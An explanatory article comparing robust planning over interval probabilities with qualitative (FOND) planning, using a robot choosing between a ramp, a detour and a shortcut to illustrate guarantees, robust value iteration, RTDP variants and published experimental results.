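# Planning against the worst-case probabilities and planning without probabilities: what each guarantees about reaching a goal, and at what cost

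## What does each way of planning assume, and what counts as a guarantee?

Planning under uncertainty means choosing actions to reach a goal without knowing for certain what each action will do. For example, a delivery robot may slip on a wet ramp, or a network may lose a message. When modellers know the probability of every outcome, they can use a standard mathematical treatment. Often they have only estimates, based on a limited number of trials or on someone's judgement. Researchers in artificial intelligence, control theory and operations research have developed two ways of planning for that case.

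In robust planning, the modeller gives each action a range of possible probabilities and looks for the plan that does best when the true probabilities are the worst in that range. In qualitative planning, the modeller lists each action's possible outcomes without probabilities and looks for a plan that reaches the goal whatever happens, or one that reaches it after enough tries. These methods give different guarantees about reaching the goal, and a plan that meets one guarantee can fail another.

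### States, actions and a robot at a ramp

Both methods describe the world in the same terms. A state describes everything about the situation at one moment that matters to the task. In each state the agent has certain actions available, and taking one leads to a next state. Some states are goals. A policy, or plan, assigns an action to each state. Both methods assume the agent always knows which state it is in; uncertainty about the current state is a separate problem with its own models.

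A policy could also depend on everything that has happened so far, but Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that such policies are awkward to store and use. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* that an agent who wants the best worst-case probability of reaching a goal loses nothing by looking only at the current state.

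Take a robot that stands at state S and has to reach the goal G. It has three actions.

- **The ramp** costs 1. With probability p the robot reaches G, and otherwise it slides back to S and may try again. The best estimate of p is 0.5, but all that the robot's designers know for sure is that p lies between 0.1 and 0.9.
- **The detour** costs 4 and always ends at G.
- **The shortcut** costs 1. With probability q, which lies between 0.9 and 0.99, the robot reaches G. Otherwise it falls into D, a dead end, meaning a state from which no action leads back towards the goal.

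In D the robot can only wait, at a cost of 1 per step. At G it stops and incurs no further cost. The robot has a real choice only at S, so there are three policies that always pick the same action there, each named after its action. Under the policy "the ramp", the robot tries the ramp again after every failure.

### When the probabilities are exact

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state s and action a, an exact probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each next state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) identify the need for precise probabilities as the model's restrictive assumption.

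A stochastic shortest path problem (SSP) is an MDP with a goal. Each step before the goal has a cost, and the aim is to reach the goal at the lowest expected total cost. Buffet and Aberdeen, in *Robust Planning with (L)RTDP*, compare it to finding the shortest path on a map where choosing a road leads to the intended place only with some probability.

Suppose that p is exactly 0.5 and the robot keeps trying the ramp. Write x for its expected total cost from S. One attempt costs 1, and with probability 1 − p the robot is back at S with the same expected cost still to pay, so

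x = 1 + (1 − p)x, and therefore x = 1/p.

At p = 0.5 the answer is 2, half the price of the detour, and the SSP solution is the ramp.

The shortcut's expected cost is infinite for any q < 1, because with probability 1 − q the robot ends up in D and incurs a cost of 1 per step forever. If waiting in D had no cost, the shortcut's expected cost would be exactly 1, and the plan with the lowest expected cost would be one that sometimes strands the robot for good. SSP theory excludes such cases by two conditions, which *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) gives in the usual form. At least one policy must be proper, meaning that it reaches the goal with probability 1, or "almost surely", and every improper policy must have infinite expected cost from at least one starting state. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020)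 notes that the second condition holds automatically when all costs are positive.

Those two papers define "proper" slightly differently. Under the 2020 definition, a proper policy must reach the goal from every state. The robot has no such policy, because nothing gets from D to G. Under the 2026 definition, the policy need only reach the goal from the state where the agent starts. The ramp and the detour are then both proper, since neither ever visits D, and this makes the second definition the useful one wherever dead ends exist.

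### Chance and ignorance

A probability such as p = 0.5 can describe two different situations. If a coin is known to be fair, the next toss is unpredictable, and no amount of study will change that. If the coin's bias is unknown, there is additional uncertainty about the bias itself, which enough tosses would reveal. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses the established names for the two, aleatoric uncertainty for chance and epistemic uncertainty for ignorance, and illustrates them with a car. Applying the same force to the car twice will not produce exactly the same speed both times, which is aleatoric uncertainty. An engineer who knows only that the car's mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kilograms has epistemic uncertainty, which better measurements reduce. Badings and colleagues see no logical justification for treating the mass as random unless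 the engineer also knows how likely the different masses are.

The ramp combines chance and ignorance, because each attempt is a toss with an unknown bias. Replacing that bias with a single number can give the wrong answer even when the odds on the bias are known. If half of all ramps have p = 0.1 and the other half p = 0.9, the robot succeeds half the time on one attempt at a random ramp, just as it would with a known p of 0.5. But its expected cost of persevering is the average of 10 and 1.11, or about 5.6, rather than the 2 it would be with a known p of 0.5, because a robot that starts on a bad ramp faces the same low p on every attempt. The detour, at a cost of 4, is now the better policy. More generally, Buffet and Aberdeen note that a plan that is optimal for the average or most probable model carries no guarantee about its cost if the true model is different.

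Robust planning separates the two kinds of doubt. In a robust MDP, each action in each state has an uncertainty set, which contains every probability distribution that its outcomes might follow. To find the worst case, the modeller treats the environment as an opponent that sees the agent's action and then picks a distribution from the set. This ensures that the plan's guarantee holds for every distribution in the set, including the true one. A robust SSP uses uncertainty sets in the same way and adds costs and a goal.

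The most common uncertainty sets give an interval for the probability of each outcome and require the probabilities to add up to 1. Badings and colleagues give the example of an action with two outcomes, the first with a probability in [0.5, 0.8] and the second in [0.2, 0.4]. The first outcome's probability must be at least 0.6, even though its interval starts at 0.5, because the second's can be at most 0.4. The ramp's intervals need no adjustment, because success has probability p, sliding back has probability 1 − p, and both range over [0.1, 0.9].

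Modellers usually also assume rectangularity: the worst-case probabilities for each state, or for each state and action, can be set independently of the others. For the robot, this lets p and q vary separately. If rain made the ramp and the shortcut worse together, the assumption would be false, but the error would be on the cautious side. As Buffet and Aberdeen note, dropping such links enlarges the set of possible models, so a plan that withstands the worst model in the larger set also withstands the worst in the real one.

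### Actions that only list their outcomes

Qualitative planning doesn't use probabilities. In a fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) domain, an action in a state has only a set of possible next states. Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, write this set as F(a, s). For the robot, F(ramp, S) is {G, S}, F(detour, S) is {G} and F(shortcut, S) is {G, D}. When an action does have probabilities, the set should contain exactly the outcomes with a probability above zero, which are called the support.

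A shortcut that fails one time in a hundred has the same list of possible outcomes as one that fails ninety-nine times in a hundred. The basic FOND model has no costs either, so it treats a detour of cost 4 the same as one of cost 400. In return, the modeller doesn't have to estimate probabilities or costs. Camacho and McIlraith, in *Strong-Cyclic Planning when Fairness is Not a Valid Assumption*, describe FOND planning as the framework for systems whose randomness is poorly understood, or whose modellers see no need to describe it.

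*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) sets out three kinds of solution to such a problem, and their names are still used.

A **weak plan** guarantees only that at least one course of events reaches the goal. The shortcut is a weak plan because one of its two outcomes is G.

A **strong plan**, such as the detour, reaches the goal whatever outcomes occur. It can never visit the same state twice, because the same events could then repeat forever. Each run therefore takes fewer steps than there are states. The lecture notes *AI Planning* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2014) describe two tasks that have no strong plan. One is opening a coconut, which people can do even though any hit may leave it unbroken. The other is building a house of cards, which may collapse halfway. In both tasks, no plan can rule out returning to an earlier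 state.

A **strong cyclic plan** may loop, but from every state it can lead to, following the plan can still reach the goal. The ramp is strong cyclic because a failure leaves the robot at S, where the next attempt can still succeed. The shortcut is not, because the plan has no way to get from D to G. A strong cyclic plan eventually reaches the goal if the outcomes are fair, which roughly means that an action repeated forever eventually produces each of its possible outcomes. Camacho and McIlraith note that every strong plan is also strong cyclic, but the ramp shows that a strong cyclic plan need not be strong.

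*A Hybridized Planner for Stochastic Domains* (Mausam, Bertoli and Weld) links FOND planning to SSPs by removing the probabilities and costs from an MDP and solving the result as a FOND problem. A strong cyclic plan for that problem is a proper policy for the original MDP, but it may have a very high expected cost because the planner ignored costs when finding it.

### Where the two traditions come from

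Qualitative planning came out of model checking, a technique with which computer scientists verify hardware and software by exploring all the behaviours that a design allows. In the late 1990s Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso, in *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, used it to construct plans that succeed regardless of the outcomes, and Traverso (1999), in *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited*, written with Daniele and Vardi, did the same for plans that work by trial and error; the 2003 paper by Cimatti and colleagues brought the three kinds of plan together. Robust planning has its roots in operations research and control. Satia and Lave published a paper on Markov decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities in the journal *Operations Research* as early as 1973, which Trevizan, Cozman and de Barros (2006), in *Unifying Nondeterministic and Probabilistic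 Planning Through Imprecise Markov Decision Processes*, cite among their predecessors. Asadi and colleagues credit the model in its present form to papers from 2005 by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, and Grand-Clément dates the growth of the field to the same years. Also in 2005, Buffet and Aberdeen brought the worst-case approach to SSPs with interval probabilities. The two lines of work met soon afterwards. Trevizan, Cozman and de Barros (2007), in *Planning under Risk and Knightian Uncertainty*, showed that planning with exact probabilities and planning with none are the two ends of one continuum, and that robust MDPs of a suitable kind cover everything between. (Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which nobody can attach odds.)

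### Four guarantees, from strongest to weakest

With both models in hand, one can line up the promises that a plan might keep.

1. The agent reaches the goal within a bounded number of steps, whatever outcomes occur.
2. The agent reaches the goal almost surely, under every distribution in the uncertainty sets.
3. The agent reaches the goal with at least a stated probability λ, under every distribution in the uncertainty sets.
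4. The agent may reach the goal: at least one course of events leads there.

Each guarantee implies the next. If every run that the outcome lists allow reaches the goal within, say, ten steps, then the probability of never reaching it is zero, however the probabilities are distributed among the listed outcomes. A worst-case probability of 1 is at least λ for any threshold λ. And if the agent reaches the goal with probability above zero, at least one possible run leads there.

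None of the implications holds in reverse, as the robot example shows. The ramp reaches G almost surely, meaning with probability 1, but not within any fixed number of steps. At the worst value, p = 0.1, the chance that n attempts all fail is 0.9 to the power n, which is 35% for 10 attempts. It drops below 10% only at the 22nd attempt and below 1% only at the 44th. The chance approaches zero as n grows, but it is never exactly zero.

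The shortcut does not meet the second promise, but it meets the third for any λ up to 0.9, its worst-case probability of success, which occurs at the lower end of the interval for q. For someone who requires 0.95, it offers only the fourth promise, that success is possible. The third promise therefore covers a range of guarantees, one for each λ. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, observe that models are simplified and imprecise, which makes it difficult to justify one threshold below 1 over another. They offer this as a reason for insisting on probability 1 even where a lower probability might be enough.

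Researchers measure the third promise by the value of a state: the highest probability of success that the agent can secure whatever the environment does. In symbols,

value(s) = sup over policies σ, inf over environments τ, of Pr(goal | s, σ, τ).

Because the value is defined with a "sup" (the least upper bound), a value of 1 could mean that some policy reaches the goal almost surely, or only that there are policies with success probabilities arbitrarily close to 1 but none equal to 1. Asadi and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper that the second case never occurs in robust MDPs with a finite number of states, so a value of 1 in these models guarantees that some policy reaches the goal almost surely.

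The fourth promise has two versions. A weak plan requires only that success be one of the listed possible outcomes. A stricter version requires the probability of success to be above zero whatever the environment chooses. The two differ when an interval includes zero. If p were known only to lie between 0 and 0.9, trying the ramp would still be a weak plan, but the environment could keep p at 0, so the robot's worst-case probability of arriving would be 0.

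### Worst-case cost is another kind of promise

None of the four guarantees covers cost. In a robust SSP, the modeller ranks policies by worst-case expected cost, which is the average total cost under the least favourable probabilities in the uncertainty sets. For the ramp, the worst case is p = 0.1, which gives an expected cost of 1/p = 10. The table lists this figure beside the guarantees.

| Policy | Kind of plan | Worst-case probability of reaching G | Strongest guarantee | Worst-case expected cost |
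|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | Strong | 1 | Within one step | 4 |
| Ramp, repeated | Strong cyclic | 1 | Almost surely, no step limit | 10 |
| Shortcut | Weak | 0.9 | With probability at least 0.9 | Infinite |

The two orderings agree here only because of the particular numbers. If the detour cost 40 instead of 4, it would still be the robot's only strong plan, but the ramp, still at 10, would be the best policy by worst-case cost. The ramp would also be best by that measure if the detour still cost 4 but tests on the ramp had narrowed the interval for p to [0.3, 0.9], which would lower the ramp's worst-case cost to 3.3. With the detour at 4, the ramp has the lower worst-case cost once the lower end of the interval passes 0.25, but the guarantees don't change at that point.

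A finite worst-case expected cost always implies the second promise, that the agent reaches the goal almost surely under every allowed distribution. If the agent had some chance of never reaching the goal under one of those distributions, it would have the same chance of running up costs forever, and the worst-case expected cost would be infinite. A finite expected cost does not imply the first promise, as the ramp's figure of 10 shows.

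An expected cost also does not limit the cost of any single journey. At p = 0.1, the robot's cost exceeds 10 whenever its first ten attempts all fail, which happens about once in three journeys. A guarantee about every journey requires a different calculation, one without probabilities. In *Robust Shortest Path Planning and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (2016), the cost of a policy is the length of the longest path that the outcomes could produce, and a policy is "proper" if its paths cannot contain a cycle, which is close to the meaning of "strong". By this measure the detour still costs 4, but the ramp has no finite cost, whatever the interval for p. This calculation is more relevant for a robot with ten units of charge, since on the worst ramp it would run flat before reaching G about one time in three.

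## How is the best plan against the worst probabilities found?

The ramp's worst-case cost of 10 was easy to find because only p was uncertain and a lower p was plainly worse. In a larger problem, the worst probabilities aren't obvious. An outcome is bad if reaching the goal from there has a high cost, and that cost depends on the rest of the plan and on the probabilities further along the way. The plan and the worst probabilities therefore have to be calculated together, which robust planners do by treating the problem as a game.

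### The robust Bellman equation

In state s the agent picks an action a, the environment picks a distribution from the uncertainty set U(s, a), and the next state is drawn at random from that distribution. The agent incurs a cost at each step until it reaches the goal, and the game between the agent and the environment is zero-sum.

When the probabilities are exact, the environment has no choice to make. Write J(s) for the lowest expected cost of getting from s to the goal, the "cost to go". The Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties each state's cost to go to those of the states that may come next:

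J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ].

Here c(s, a) is the cost of the step, the sum runs over the next states s′, and J is 0 at the goal. An agent that knows J needs to look only one step ahead, because the action that gives the minimum in a state is the best one there.

The robust form inserts the environment's move between the agent's choice and the draw of the next state:

J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + max over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) J(s′) ].

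Buffet and Aberdeen took this worst-case approach from Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001). They rely on a proof by Patek and Bertsekas (1999) that such games have a solution and that repeatedly applying the equation converges to it.

For the robot at the ramp, the shortcut drops out at once, since the cost to go from the dead end D is infinite. That leaves

J(S) = min( 1 + max over p of (1 − p) J(S), 4 ),

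with p between 0.1 and 0.9. Because J(S) is positive, the environment does the most harm at p = 0.1, and the equation becomes J(S) = min(1 + 0.9 J(S), 4). The value 4 solves it: one attempt on the ramp followed by the best plan from S would cost 1 + 3.6 = 4.6, which is more than the detour's 4. The ramp's own worst-case cost of 10 does not solve it, because an agent that faced a cost of 10 could switch to the detour. The best robust plan is therefore the detour.

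### Why the environment may choose separately for each action

Rectangularity allows the robust equation to take a separate maximum for each state and action. Grand-Clément explains its effect by comparing the two players. A policy chooses an action for each state, independently of the choices in other states. Under rectangularity, the environment likewise chooses a distribution for each state and action independently. Once the agent's policy is fixed, finding the worst probabilities is then an ordinary MDP with the environment as the decision-maker, and the usual methods solve it.

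Letting the environment set the probabilities separately for each action can make it a more powerful opponent than the real world may contain. Buffet and Aberdeen (2004) give an example in *Planning with Robust (L)RTDP*, the longer report behind their published paper. A footballer can shoot left or right at a goalkeeper who dives left with an unknown probability. If that probability has to be the same for both shots, the footballer can choose a side by tossing a coin and score half the time, whatever the probability is. If the environment may set it separately for each shot, the worst goalkeeper always dives toward the ball and the footballer never scores. Buffet and Aberdeen concede that this is unrealistic, though it errs on the side of caution.

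A milder assumption, s-rectangularity, lies between these cases. It lets the environment choose independently for each state, but the environment must choose the distributions for all the actions in a state together, like the goalkeeper whose dive cannot depend on the shot. An agent may then do best by choosing at random, as the footballer does. When the environment can choose separately for each state and action, the agent never needs to randomize.

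A variation on the robot's problem shows how much the extra caution can add to the expected cost. Suppose the way to G led over two ramps, one after the other, and a side wind helped on one and hindered on the other. Each attempt costs 1 and succeeds with probability w on the first ramp and 1 − w on the second, where w lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Climbing both has an expected cost of 1/w + 1/(1 − w), which is at most about 11.1. A rectangular model lets the environment choose a bad wind for each ramp separately, so its worst case is 10 + 10 = 20. If a road around the hill cost 15, a robust planner using the rectangular model would take the road, although the climb costs only about 11.1 on average in the worst wind.

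With only two ramps, one could keep the link between them. For general uncertainty sets, however, Grand-Clément shows that even computing the worst case of a single given policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly. The proof, adapted from earlier work by Goh and colleagues, starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a round trip can pass through each town on a map exactly once. It turns this problem into a robust MDP with only one action, so the agent has nothing to decide. The states are the towns, and the environment picks the probabilities of moving along the roads between them, with the extra rule that the probabilities of entering each town must also add up to 1. The agent earns a reward whenever it is in its home town, so the worst probabilities are those that keep it away longest. The extra rule keeps the average time between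 visits home from exceeding the number of towns, and the environment can make every return take exactly that long only if such a round trip exists. Computing the worst case would therefore settle whether one exists. The extra rule makes the problem hard because it ties the probabilities in one town to those in all the others.

Grand-Clément also proves a converse for problems with discounted rewards, in which later rewards count for less. If a robust Bellman equation of the kind above gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting point and discount, then the uncertainty set must be rectangular after all mixtures of its members are added to it. Without rectangularity, planners can still solve particular problems, but they cannot rely on the step-by-step equation in general.

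### Probabilities that stay fixed and probabilities that change

An uncertainty set does not specify whether the environment chooses the probabilities once, before the journey begins, or again at every visit to a state. The probabilities are fixed for an icy ramp whose grip nobody has measured, but they change if gusts of wind alter the ramp between attempts. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) calls these two readings static and dynamic.

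For the ramp, it makes no difference whether the environment picks p once or picks again at each attempt, because it picks 0.1 either way. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove the general result for expected total costs. If the probability sets are rectangular and have flat sides and finitely many corners, as interval sets do, the planner and the environment both have best strategies that ignore the past, so the environment gains nothing from being able to change the probabilities over time.

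The two readings give different worst cases when the probabilities are linked. On the two windy ramps, the right worst case is 11.1 if the wind holds all day and 20 if it can turn between the first ramp and the second. Grand-Clément proves that, against a policy that looks only at the current state, an environment that chooses afresh after seeing each state and action does exactly as much harm as one that chooses once from the smallest rectangular set containing the original. Assuming rectangularity therefore overstates the worst case when linked probabilities stay fixed, but is accurate when they can change at any time.

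It also follows that the robust plan takes no action just to gain information. The robot could try the ramp once and take the detour if it slid back. This would cost only 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 on average at p = 0.9, but 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 at p = 0.1, and only the worst case counts in choosing the robust plan. Memory becomes useful when the probabilities stay fixed and mixtures of the possible options are excluded. In an example of Grand-Clément's, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other always to a bad one, but the agent does not know which. An agent that remembers its first try chooses correctly from then on, whereas the best policy without memory picks either action with equal probability at every visit and gets half the reward.

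### Finding the worst distribution inside a set of intervals

The robust equation contains a maximum over infinitely many distributions. When the probabilities are given as intervals, a short sorting procedure finds this maximum. For example, an action might have three possible outcomes, A, B and C, whose costs to go are 10, 4 and 0.

1. Sort the outcomes from the most expensive to the cheapest: A, B, C.
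2. Give each outcome the lowest probability that its interval allows. Here these are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 0.5, so 0.5 is left to hand out.
3. Go down the list and raise each outcome as far as its interval permits until nothing is left. A rises from 0.1 to its maximum of 0.5, which uses 0.4. B receives the last 0.1 and rises to 0.3. C stays at 0.2.

| Outcome | Cost to go | Interval | Nominal probability | Worst-case probability |
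|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | [0.1, 0.5] | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | [0.2, 0.6] | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | [0.2, 0.6] | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Expected cost | | | 4.6 | 6.2 |

No other permitted distribution has a higher expected cost, because the intervals now allow probability to move only from a higher-cost outcome to a lower-cost one. Sorting the outcomes in the opposite order gives the best case, (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), with an expected cost of 2.2. If each transition has its own cost, the planner adds that cost to the cost to go before sorting.

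The worst distribution must be recomputed whenever the costs to go change, which happens throughout the calculation. Suppose a later estimate put B's cost at 12 instead of 4. B would then head the list, and the worst distribution would be (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), with an expected cost of 9.2. The old distribution would give only 8.6, understating the worst expected cost. Buffet and Aberdeen observe that the list is usually still nearly in order from the previous round, so they use a sorting method that is fast on such lists.

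Other uncertainty sets need other procedures. Meggendorfer and colleagues show that finding the inner maximum takes only modest computation for a wide range of them. If linear inequalities define the set, finding the maximum is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem. If the modeller lists the set's corners, trying each corner is enough. They also cover sets that contain every distribution within a given distance of an estimate, for several ways of measuring distance.

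### Robust value iteration on the ramp

To solve the Bellman equation, value iteration starts with a guess for J, usually 0 everywhere, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats. Robust value iteration does the same with the robust equation, finding the worst distribution for every state and action in every round.

For the robot with the ramp and the detour, each round computes min(1 + 0.9 J(S), 4). Starting from 0, the estimates of J(S) are 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 and 4. In the fifth round the ramp would give 1 + 0.9 × 3.44 = 4.10, so the minimum switches to the detour and the estimate stays at 4. The early estimates favour the ramp because they count only a few steps. The third, for example, includes the cost of at most three attempts. After enough rounds, the cost of repeated failures exceeds the detour's fixed cost.

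The equation also shows why the ramp is better than the detour when l, the lower end of the ramp's interval, is above 1/4. With J(S) at 4, one more attempt on the ramp followed by the detour gives a total of 1 + (1 − l) × 4 = 5 − 4l, which is less than 4 for any such l. For the interval [0.3, 0.9], the estimates are 1, 1.7, 2.19, 2.53, 2.77 and so on, approaching 3.33, and the ramp is better than the detour in every round. The remaining error shrinks by 30% each round but never reaches zero, so the planner has to decide when to stop.

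Widening the interval to [0, 1] leads to the shortest-path calculation without probabilities. The environment can then put the whole probability on the worst outcome, the weighted sum disappears, and the equation becomes

J(s) = min over a of max over s′ of [ c(s, a, s′) + J(s′) ].

Bertsekas studies this equation in *Robust Shortest Path Planning and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming*. For the robot, the successive estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 again, because every attempt on the ramp is now certain to fail. Bertsekas shows that the problem has a solution if at least one policy leads from every state to the goal with no possible cycle, and every cycle that another policy permits has a positive cost. The first condition can be tested by starting with a set that contains only the goal and repeatedly adding any state that has an action whose outcomes are all in the set. In the robot's problem,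 S is added because of the detour but D never is, so D must be removed for the condition to hold. When no cost is negative, a method like Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finishes in as many steps as there are states.

### Planning by simulated journeys

Value iteration updates every state in every round, including states that no sensible plan would visit. Real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), which Barto, Bradtke and Singh published in 1995, updates only the states it reaches on simulated journeys from the starting state. In each state, it computes the cost of every action from the current estimates, picks the action with the lowest cost, updates the estimate for that state, and draws the next state at random. When a journey reaches the goal, another begins.

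The initial estimates must not be too high, and starting at 0 ensures this when all costs are positive. The planner then underestimates the cost of an action it has not yet examined, so it tries the action, and the estimate rises until the action is either confirmed as the best or has a higher estimate than another. If an initial estimate were too high, the planner might never try a good action. The method finds good plans early but converges slowly to exact values, because the simulation seldom produces rare outcomes and so seldom updates the states they lead to. Labelled RTDP (LRTDP), by Bonet and Geffner (2003), marks states as solved when their estimates have stopped changing, and then stops updating them.

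Buffet and Aberdeen made RTDP and LRTDP robust by using two models. The planner updates its estimates with the worst distribution, which the sorting procedure finds, but draws the next state from a distribution in the interior of the uncertainty set. At the robot's ramp, every update assumes p = 0.1, while the simulated robot might climb with p = 0.5. After five updates at S, the planner chooses the detour, just as value iteration does.

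Drawing the next state from the worst distribution would leave the plan without actions for some states the robot may reach. Suppose the robot on the ramp may also come to rest on a ledge, from which one further step of cost 1 always leads to G. The intervals are [0.3, 0.9] for G, [0.1, 0.7] for sliding back to S and [0, 0.2] for the ledge. The ramp's worst-case cost is 3.33, so climbing is better than the detour. The worst distribution is 0.3 for G, 0.7 for S and 0 for the ledge, because the ledge is better for the robot than S. A simulation using this distribution would never visit the ledge or work out what to do there, but the real robot may well land on it. A distribution inside the set, rather than on its edge, gives every possible outcome a probability above zero, so the simulated journeys sooner or later visit every state the robot could encounter under the plan. The estimates for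 those states still use the worst-case probabilities for everything that happens afterwards.

Buffet and Aberdeen prove that robust RTDP converges with probability 1 to the right costs and a best plan for all such states. They assume that the goal has cost 0, at least one policy is proper, every step before the goal has a positive cost, and no initial estimate is too high.

### What Buffet and Aberdeen measured

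Their smallest test has the same structure as the ramp. An agent in a single state has two actions, each of which either takes it to the goal or leaves it where it is. The first succeeds with a known probability of 0.3 and costs 1 per attempt. The second costs slightly less, 0.8 if it succeeds and 0.9 if it fails, but its probability of success lies between 0.1 and 0.5, with 0.3 as the most likely value. An ordinary planner uses 0.3 for both and picks the second action because it costs less. The robust planner picks the first.

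Their second comparison uses a 15-task plan for building a skyscraper. At four points, they let the planner choose between a task with a high but very uncertain probability of success and one with a lower but exactly known probability. Most of the cost here comes from failure, and a cost of 500 corresponds to a failure probability of roughly 50%.

| Problem | Plan | Normal model | Pessimistic model | Optimistic model |
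|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions | Ordinary | 2.90 | 8.90 | 1.70 |
| Two actions | Robust | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Skyscraper | Ordinary | 284 | 732 | 114 |
| Skyscraper | Robust | 500 | 563 | 404 |

In both problems the robust plan does much better than the ordinary one under the pessimistic model and worse under the other two. On the small problem its cost is 0.43 higher under the normal model and 5.57 lower under the pessimistic one. On the skyscraper it is 216 higher and 169 lower. Buffet and Aberdeen designed both problems so that the two planners would disagree, so the figures illustrate the trade-off but not how often it arises. They also tested a more realistic case, a small military operation of 18 tasks, where they added random intervals of up to 30% either way to planning data that had none. The robust planner again chose a different plan, with a worst-case cost of 972 instead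 of 1,066.

In the mountain car, a standard test problem, a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to leave a valley, because its engine is too weak to drive straight up. Buffet and Aberdeen divided the car's positions and speeds into a 32 by 32 grid, sampled 1,000 transitions for every state and action, and used the 95% confidence intervals as the uncertainty sets. The expected time to the goal was more than 2.5 times as long in the robust calculation as in the ordinary one.

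With 1,000 samples, such an interval extends at most about 3 percentage points on either side of the estimate. The predicted time can still grow by a factor of 2.5 because the worst probabilities shift the odds in the same harmful direction at every step of a long journey, and small losses of speed add up to extra swings across the valley. This factor compares the predicted times under the worst and the likely probabilities. It does not measure how much longer a car that follows the robust plan would take in practice, which could be much less.

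Buffet and Aberdeen also counted how many updates each method needed to converge. On the mountain car problem, robust LRTDP needed 11.06 million updates and robust value iteration needed 8.31 million, although robust LRTDP found good plans sooner. On a sailing problem, where the best routes keep to the diagonal of a lake and the planner can ignore most of the water, robust LRTDP needed 0.60 million updates, compared with 5.22 million for robust value iteration.

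### When a robust solution exists

The worst-case cost is finite only for a policy that is proper under every distribution in the uncertainty sets. The ramp satisfies this because the lower bound on p is above zero. If p could be 0 and there were no detour, the equation would become J(S) = 1 + J(S), which has no finite solution, and the estimates in value iteration would rise by 1 every round forever. RTDP would also fail, because a simulated journey might never end.

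A planner can test for this before it starts, but probability intervals complicate the test. Buffet's *Fast Reachability Analysis for Uncertain SSPs* starts from the fact that the environment can rule out an outcome if the lower bound of its probability is 0, though it may not be able to rule out several such outcomes together. Suppose an action has three outcomes, each with a probability between 0 and 0.6. The environment can set any one of them to 0, but not two, because the third would then need a probability of 1. If the goal is still within reach from two of the three, the agent therefore has at least a 0.4 chance of landing in one of those two. Buffet's method lists, for every state and action, the smallest groups of outcomes that the environment cannot rule out together, and then works backwards from the goal. A state passes the test if one of its groups consists entirely of states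 that have already passed.

Buffet found that passing the test did not guarantee a workable calculation. On the sailing problem, which has no true dead ends, robust LRTDP still got stuck in parts of the lake from which escape was possible but very unlikely. Buffet fixed this by treating any transition whose lower bound was under 0.01 as one that the environment could rule out. Another drawback of the test is that it examines every state, including the many that RTDP would never visit. For states that fail the test, a planner needs an aim other than reaching the goal with certainty.

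Robust ILAO*, a later algorithm for SSPs with intervals, also avoids working through the full set of states, but without random journeys. Algorithms in this family keep a partial plan that starts at the initial state. They follow the currently best actions to the edge of the explored states, add the new states found there, and update the costs from the edge back to the start. They stop when the best plan no longer leads to any unexplored state and its costs have settled. The robust version uses the worst distribution in every update. It converges to the best worst-case costs if the initial estimates are not too high, the same condition that RTDP needs, and it outperformed robust LRTDP in its designers' experiments. Because it follows every possible outcome of each chosen action instead of sampling outcomes, rare outcomes do not slow it down as they slow RTDP.

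### Solving the game with error bounds

All these methods stop when the estimates have almost stopped changing, which can be far too early. If the robot had only the ramp and the lower bound for p were 0.001, the true worst-case cost would be 1,000. A planner that stops once a round changes the estimate by less than 0.01 would stop after about 4,600 rounds, with an estimate of 990. The error of 10 is about a thousand times the last change, and it cannot be seen from the calculation. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models, uses a stopping rule of this kind.

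Their own method uses the link between robust MDPs and stochastic games, which are two-player games that also involve chance. Satia and Lave had already noted the resemblance in 1973, as Grand-Clément recounts. Adding a new state for every pair of a state and an action makes the link exact. The agent moves in the original states and the environment moves in the new ones. When the robot chooses the ramp, the game passes to the state "S, ramp", where the environment chooses p and chance then determines whether the robot climbs or slides. The environment can choose any p from 0.1 to 0.9, but it needs only the two extremes, because a random choice between them can reproduce any value in between.

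Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that the game and the robust problem have the same value for expected total costs and rewards, including those of SSPs, and for long-run averages, so results about stochastic games carry over. Chatterjee and colleagues had built such games explicitly for long-run averages earlier in 2024. These games can be very large, because an action with many uncertain outcomes can have an exponential number of corners. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid building the game by solving the inner maximum directly, for instance with the sorting procedure, to find the environment's best move. Their program handles a million states in under a minute.

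To know when to stop, the planner computes two sequences of estimates, one never above the true value and one never below it. The gap between them bounds the error at every step, so the planner can stop once the gap is small enough. For the ramp with the lower bound of 0.001, the lower sequence could start at 0 and the upper one at 2,000. When the lower estimate reached 990, the upper one would be about 1,010, and the gap of 20 would mean that the calculation was not finished.

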